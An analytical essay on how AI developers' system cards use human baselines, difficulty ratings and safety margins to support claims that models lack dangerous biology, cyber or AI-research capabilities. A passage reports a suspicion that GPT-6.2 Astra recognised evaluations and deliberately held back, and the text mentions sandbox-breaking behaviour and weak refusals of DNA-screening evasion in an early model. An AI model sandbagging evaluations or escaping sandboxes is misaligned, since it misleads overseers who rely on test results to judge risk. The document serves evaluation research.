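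Evaluators can check how well human time predicts a model's success on their own tasks. On METR's tasks, doubling the human time multiplies a model's odds of failure by about 1.8. METR considers time horizons meaningless for a benchmark if this multiplier is below 1.28 for most models. With a multiplier of 1.28, a model would have about a 28% chance of success at a 14-fold margin, compared with 9% at 1.8, and a 15% chance at a 120-fold margin, compared with under 2%.

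Video questions fall into this weak group. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. But METR used video length as a substitute for human time, and people can skip through long videos, so measured human times might have predicted the results better.

Tasks of the same length also differ a lot in difficulty for AI within METR's own suite. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that a sizable share of the tasks are as hard for AI as tasks that take people 22 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian also found that when an AI system attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if human time were all that mattered. Something about the tasks other than their length often decides whether a system can do them.

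Nguyen and Fithian still find that human time is a good predictor across the whole suite. The exception is between 2 and 30 minutes, where their curve is flat, so knowing whether a task takes a person five minutes or 20 barely helps predict whether a model can do it. This may also help explain BRIDGE's poor results on SWE-bench, where annotators estimated that 455 of the 500 problems would take under an hour. If five-minute and 20-minute tasks are equally hard for AI, models' results can't be used to tell them apart.

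The relationship could flatten again for tasks longer than METR's maximum of about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it won't. Suppose a model stops succeeding at 16-hour tasks and the threshold is a month of full-time work, which leaves a safety margin of about tenfold. If the curve is flat there, a small improvement would close that gap. Timing people on month-long tasks wouldn't show whether the curve is flat there, because evaluators can measure how hard those tasks are for AI only once some models begin to solve them.

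## How safety claims about released models have used ratings and baselines

Developers publish their inability claims in system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that accompany new models. The human comparisons in these reports are usually skill tiers, biologists' scores on the same questions or, for the newest models, experts' opinions of the model's work. They are rarely completion times.

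### A wide margin in 2024

In August 2024, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o rated the model below "medium" cyber risk in its framework at the time. That level required a model to make human attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed for important tasks. OpenAI tested this indirectly, with 172 capture-the-flag challenges from competitions for high-school students, university students and professionals. Given ten attempts at each challenge, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the university ones and 1% of the professional ones.

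OpenAI took its difficulty ratings from the audiences the competition organisers had in mind, and it didn't need anything more precise. Rating errors alone could make the claim false only if most of the challenges written for teenagers were about as hard as the work of professional attackers. Timing people would have measured the margin without changing the conclusion. The choice of test was a bigger weakness, because the threshold concerned people working with AI and OpenAI had tested the model alone.

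Even this margin was gone within two years, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in a newer model.

### The biological safeguards of 2025

In biology, the safety margins disappeared sooner. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it reserves for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make weapons such as known pathogens. Anthropic had run ten kinds of test, including a trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, and could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold (*System card*, 2025). In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google also took precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model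 Card*, 2025).

Developers have reported different amounts of human data. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reports on seven developers' models. It rates Anthropic's biological and chemical testing of Opus 4 as highly detailed, with results for people and other AI models, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, with some human baselines. The institute found no biological or chemical testing of DeepSeek's R1.

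In Anthropic's planning trial, people with only the internet scored 25% on average and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, each give or take 13 percentage points. The model raised scores about 2.5-fold, but at the extremes of those ranges the true increase could have been as small as 1.3-fold or larger than sixfold. A larger trial might have shown that the model helped only a little, or that the safeguards should have been introduced earlier.

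However, Anthropic probably could not have run a trial in time that would have let it return to an inability claim. Active Site's laboratory trial that summer was too small to rule out a large benefit from AI. Ruling out meaningful help would have required a much larger trial, and better models would have arrived before it finished.

More participants could have mattered for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that Anthropic released on the same day without ASL-3 protections. People who used it in the planning trial scored 42%, give or take 11 points. That range reaches 53%, and the range for Opus 4 starts at 50%, so the trial did not clearly separate the model that needed the protections from the one that supposedly didn't. Anthropic also had other test results for both models, but this comparison was the closest to the harm it was worried about.

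### Claims about the newest models

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer claimed that their best models couldn't help novices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, distinguishes two biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

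*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the corresponding claims for the next version, released in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's corresponding claims. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* summarises a claim by Google about cyberattacks.

| Model | Capability the developer says it lacks | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Replacing rare weapons experts (CB-2) | Experts' grades for plans people wrote with the model | No plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
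| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Fully autonomous cyber operations with new kinds of attack | Hacking benchmarks | One benchmark nearly exhausted, 39% solved on another |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Doubling the pace of Anthropic's AI progress | Estimate from the trend in capabilities | 1.88-fold, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical capability in biology | Automated tests, a simulated laboratory, two experts' opinions | Mixed |
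| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Critical capability in cybersecurity | Google's own cyber evaluations | Above the alert level, below the critical one |

#### Replacing a rare expert

Anthropic's test for CB-2 gave people 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements. The graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the company's Opus 5.5 model. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought they couldn't have done the task in 16 hours without the model.

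These figures are difficulty ratings. If a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate implies that the model made people about 7.5 times as fast. If the graders underestimated the work by as much as the finance professional in FrontierFinance did, the true speedup would be about 11 times. But the participants may have given the model too much credit, as people did in METR's early-2025 study of AI's effect on their working time. Comparing them with a group that worked without the model would have measured the speedup.

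The inability claim still holds because it doesn't depend on speed. Anthropic's graders thought the plans wouldn't work, and found that the model often overestimated how new an idea was or cited research that was only loosely relevant. These assessments are direct evidence about whether the model can supply a rare expert's judgement. They are also opinions, and thezvi, who agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, asks what score would have changed it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence for Mythos 5.1, also agrees that the model is unlikely to have crossed CB-2 but objects that the finding relies on subjective judgements by a small number of experts.

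Anthropic has also compared a model's measured performance with that of specialists. Section 2 of hugobowne's summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a biological sequence design task. The model's average score was above the 75th percentile of people from the top of the American job market in machine learning and biology, and it was the first model to nearly match the leading experts. In a separate virology trial, participants with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical mistakes, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants with the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical mistakes.

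Five months later, Anthropic still judged that the stronger Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. The support for this claim comes from open-ended work, for which Anthropic has only graders' opinions. The measured baseline for sequence design can't support it, because the models are no longer clearly weaker than the experts on that task.

OpenAI similarly classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as High but not Critical in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, nearly three times the experts' 21.6%, so human baselines of this kind can now only confirm that the model is capable.

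OpenAI has turned to research tasks for evidence about the higher threshold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's report on them. In one task, the model reads about an experiment and estimates how likely the result is to support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results by seven academics, so the model can't have seen them in training. This is one of the few biology tasks for which a human baseline would be easy to collect, since a biologist could write down each probability in a few minutes. But with only 21 results, even a large gap between the model and the biologists could be due to chance.

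Another test, by Sequitur Research, simulated several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiment, run the instruments and recover from mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning result. Until it does, nobody can calculate a safety margin from this test, even with an accurate estimate of how long the work would take a person.

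The clearest support for OpenAI's claim comes from two experts in pandemic science, who used a version of Astra without safeguards to look for dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so their conclusion is better evidence about that kind of attacker than about a trained biologist, who would know which answers to pursue. OpenAI's account also doesn't compare the model's ideas with a human baseline from the same exercise.

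Among outside testers, Sequitur found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. If Thezvi is right, the model can do more than its scores show, and better human baselines wouldn't reveal this.

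#### Failed cyber tasks that didn't save the claim

In mid-2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity because it judged that the model couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. That judgment may well have been correct. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, reached Critical in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the evidence combined benchmarks and expert assessments.

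GPT-6.2 Astra also reached Critical, although it still failed some very hard tasks. It solved none of the 15 challenges involving fully protected targets that the security company Irregular gave it. If those challenges were a random sample of such targets, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI could reasonably have made a narrow inability claim about the best-defended systems, but not one covering the whole threshold, because the model had succeeded elsewhere. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

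The targets in Irregular's challenges were examples of what the threshold describes, so evaluators could interpret success or failure directly, without needing to estimate how long the challenges would take a person.

Anthropic still makes an inability claim in cybersecurity, which is that Mythos 5.2 can't conduct operations "completely and autonomously" while developing new attacks and adapting to keep its access. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, the model solved 341 of 869 tasks. Some of the rest are impossible, so an unknown share of the 528 failures isn't evidence about the model. One human success on a sample of the unsolved tasks would help establish that share. Even then, the benchmark would be weak evidence about the persistence that the threshold also requires, because writing an exploit is only part of a long operation.

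#### A twofold threshold and a 1.88-fold estimate

Anthropic's claim about AI research has a numerical threshold and estimate, so its safety margin is easy to calculate. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The estimate is 1.88, which leaves a margin of only 1.06-fold, and the upper end of the range is above the threshold. Thezvi adds that 32 of 100 repeated fits gave a value of two or more, and argues that Anthropic can't confidently say its model is below the threshold.

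METR's separate estimate of about 1.9-fold, which thezvi also cites, is for a later internal model and does not directly measure Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's claim about the released model could therefore still be true, but that seems unlikely. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in an updated stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, because its policy also counts progress it expects from future models.

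Task times played little part in this decision. In its September card, Anthropic had described Mythos 5.1 as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", a comparison with a named human group, and supported this partly with a list of qualitative shortcomings. METR then reported that an early version of Mythos 5.2 could solve most of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of academic work. The conclusion about a doubling would hardly change if the tasks really took two weeks or two months, because it depends on how fast the company as a whole is improving its models.

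### What frameworks and the EU code ask for

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included an explicit safety margin. The company planned to test its models every time effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and aimed for a sixfold buffer so that a model wouldn't pass the threshold before its next test. The buffer was measured in effective compute, so converting it into a ratio of task times requires knowing how quickly training lengthens a model's time horizon.

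The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a particular route. Because a model just below that level has no spare margin, Google also sets a lower alert threshold as a buffer, meant to warn it that a model could reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so Google can claim only that the model is below the critical level, with little margin by its own standard.

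Developers can also change a margin by redefining the threshold. The table of contents of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research. Such changes may well be improvements, but margins measured before and after them aren't comparable.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to set a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Historical accuracy would include rating errors, so a developer that knows its experts have underrated the difficulty of tasks by a factor of two should allow for at least that much. However, the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and it lists studies of how much AI helps people as one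 of several suitable test methods.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft written for an imaginary developer, includes standards for qualified evaluators, adequate resources and rigorous tests. A company can meet requirements like these and still choose a margin that its difficulty data can't support. If it reported the details listed in the STREAM reporting standard, outsiders could at least see that the margin was unsupported.

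### Objections to the reports

Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that companies' evaluation reports mostly don't support their conclusions. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI placed it just below the High threshold without explaining why those results were reassuring or what result would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic have since stopped making safety claims about whether their models help novices, so the objection no longer applies there. It still applies to the higher thresholds, where thezvi makes the same complaint about CB-2 and OpenAI has no threshold for the laboratory simulation.

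Developers could reasonably defend using judgement on the grounds that no single score captures whether a model can replace a rare expert, and that a fixed cut-off would be false precision. But they could still describe, before testing, the kind of result that would make them conclude the model had crossed the line. Writing this down would take almost no effort, and would prevent experts from adjusting their standards after seeing the scores.

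In 2024, Luca Righetti argued that tests for dangerous capabilities should be harder. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model isn't dangerous, but passing one doesn't settle whether it is, and models were about to pass most of the easy tests. Roughly this happened in biology in 2025, when companies could no longer show that their models were safe but had no test that would show they were dangerous.

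Developers now use much harder tests, including unpublished experiments and research tasks that represent a month of work. But a model that fails a month-long task may still be able to do a week of dangerous work, so a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs tasks just below the threshold as well as far above it.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) compares evaluations to laboratory experiments and asks what each one measured and which claims the measurement supports. For instance, a model's ability to find errors inserted into published protocols doesn't show that it can help someone fix a failed experiment. Batalis mostly warns against inferring too much ability from a good score, but the same reasoning applies to poor scores. Anthropic had graders rate the feasibility of plans that people wrote in 16 hours. To conclude from those ratings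 that the model can't replace a rare expert over a project of months or years, the company has to assume that more time wouldn't produce much better plans.

Batalis doesn't regard this as a criticism of the evaluations, since no single test has to answer every question. Timing experts on a 16-hour exercise to get a human baseline would make that measurement more accurate, but extrapolating from 16 hours to a whole weapons programme would still require an assumption.

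### Assuming the threshold is crossed

A developer can avoid these problems by assuming that its model has the dangerous ability and adding safeguards. It then makes no inability claim that errors in difficulty ratings could undermine. The three companies did this in 2025, and Anthropic kept its existing biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 while remaining unsure about CB-2.

Short release schedules make this approach attractive. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the public release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks apart. A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, so a developer that waited for one would often get results about a model it had already replaced.

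Legitimate users bear much of the burden of safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards redirected requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). The burden was heavier for biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring risky fields such as virology and toxicology.

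Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Users who trigger a block get an answer from an older model, so they lose whatever advantage the newer model has. Organisations can also apply for the less restricted Mythos version, which shifts some of the burden to vetting.

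OpenAI's users face a similar loss in cybersecurity. The company acknowledges that its stricter limits on GPT-6.2 block some legitimate vulnerability research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

A developer that adds safeguards as a precaution has to show that they work, instead of showing that the model lacks the capability. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external biology filters switched off and asked it to help evade the screening of DNA orders. The model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. With its full set of safeguards, the model had refused throughout. Finding and fixing this weakness took weeks and did not require recruiting people for a human baseline.

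Adding safeguards as a precaution doesn't work for open-weight models, because users can remove them. Developers must either give evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability or keep the weights private.

gentic.news argues that frameworks with only a final threshold encourage developers to conclude that they haven't crossed it, and proposes intermediate warning levels that would trigger some protections earlier. Google's alert thresholds already resemble this. The advantage is that the developer can respond to weak evidence with a modest measure, and doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and paying the full price of the highest level.

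At the highest capability level, the burden on the developer is considerable because it begins before release. After OpenAI decided in the summer of 2026 that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it encrypted copies of the model, monitored all its tool use and restricted its deployment inside the company. It also paused any internal work that didn't yet meet the new rules.
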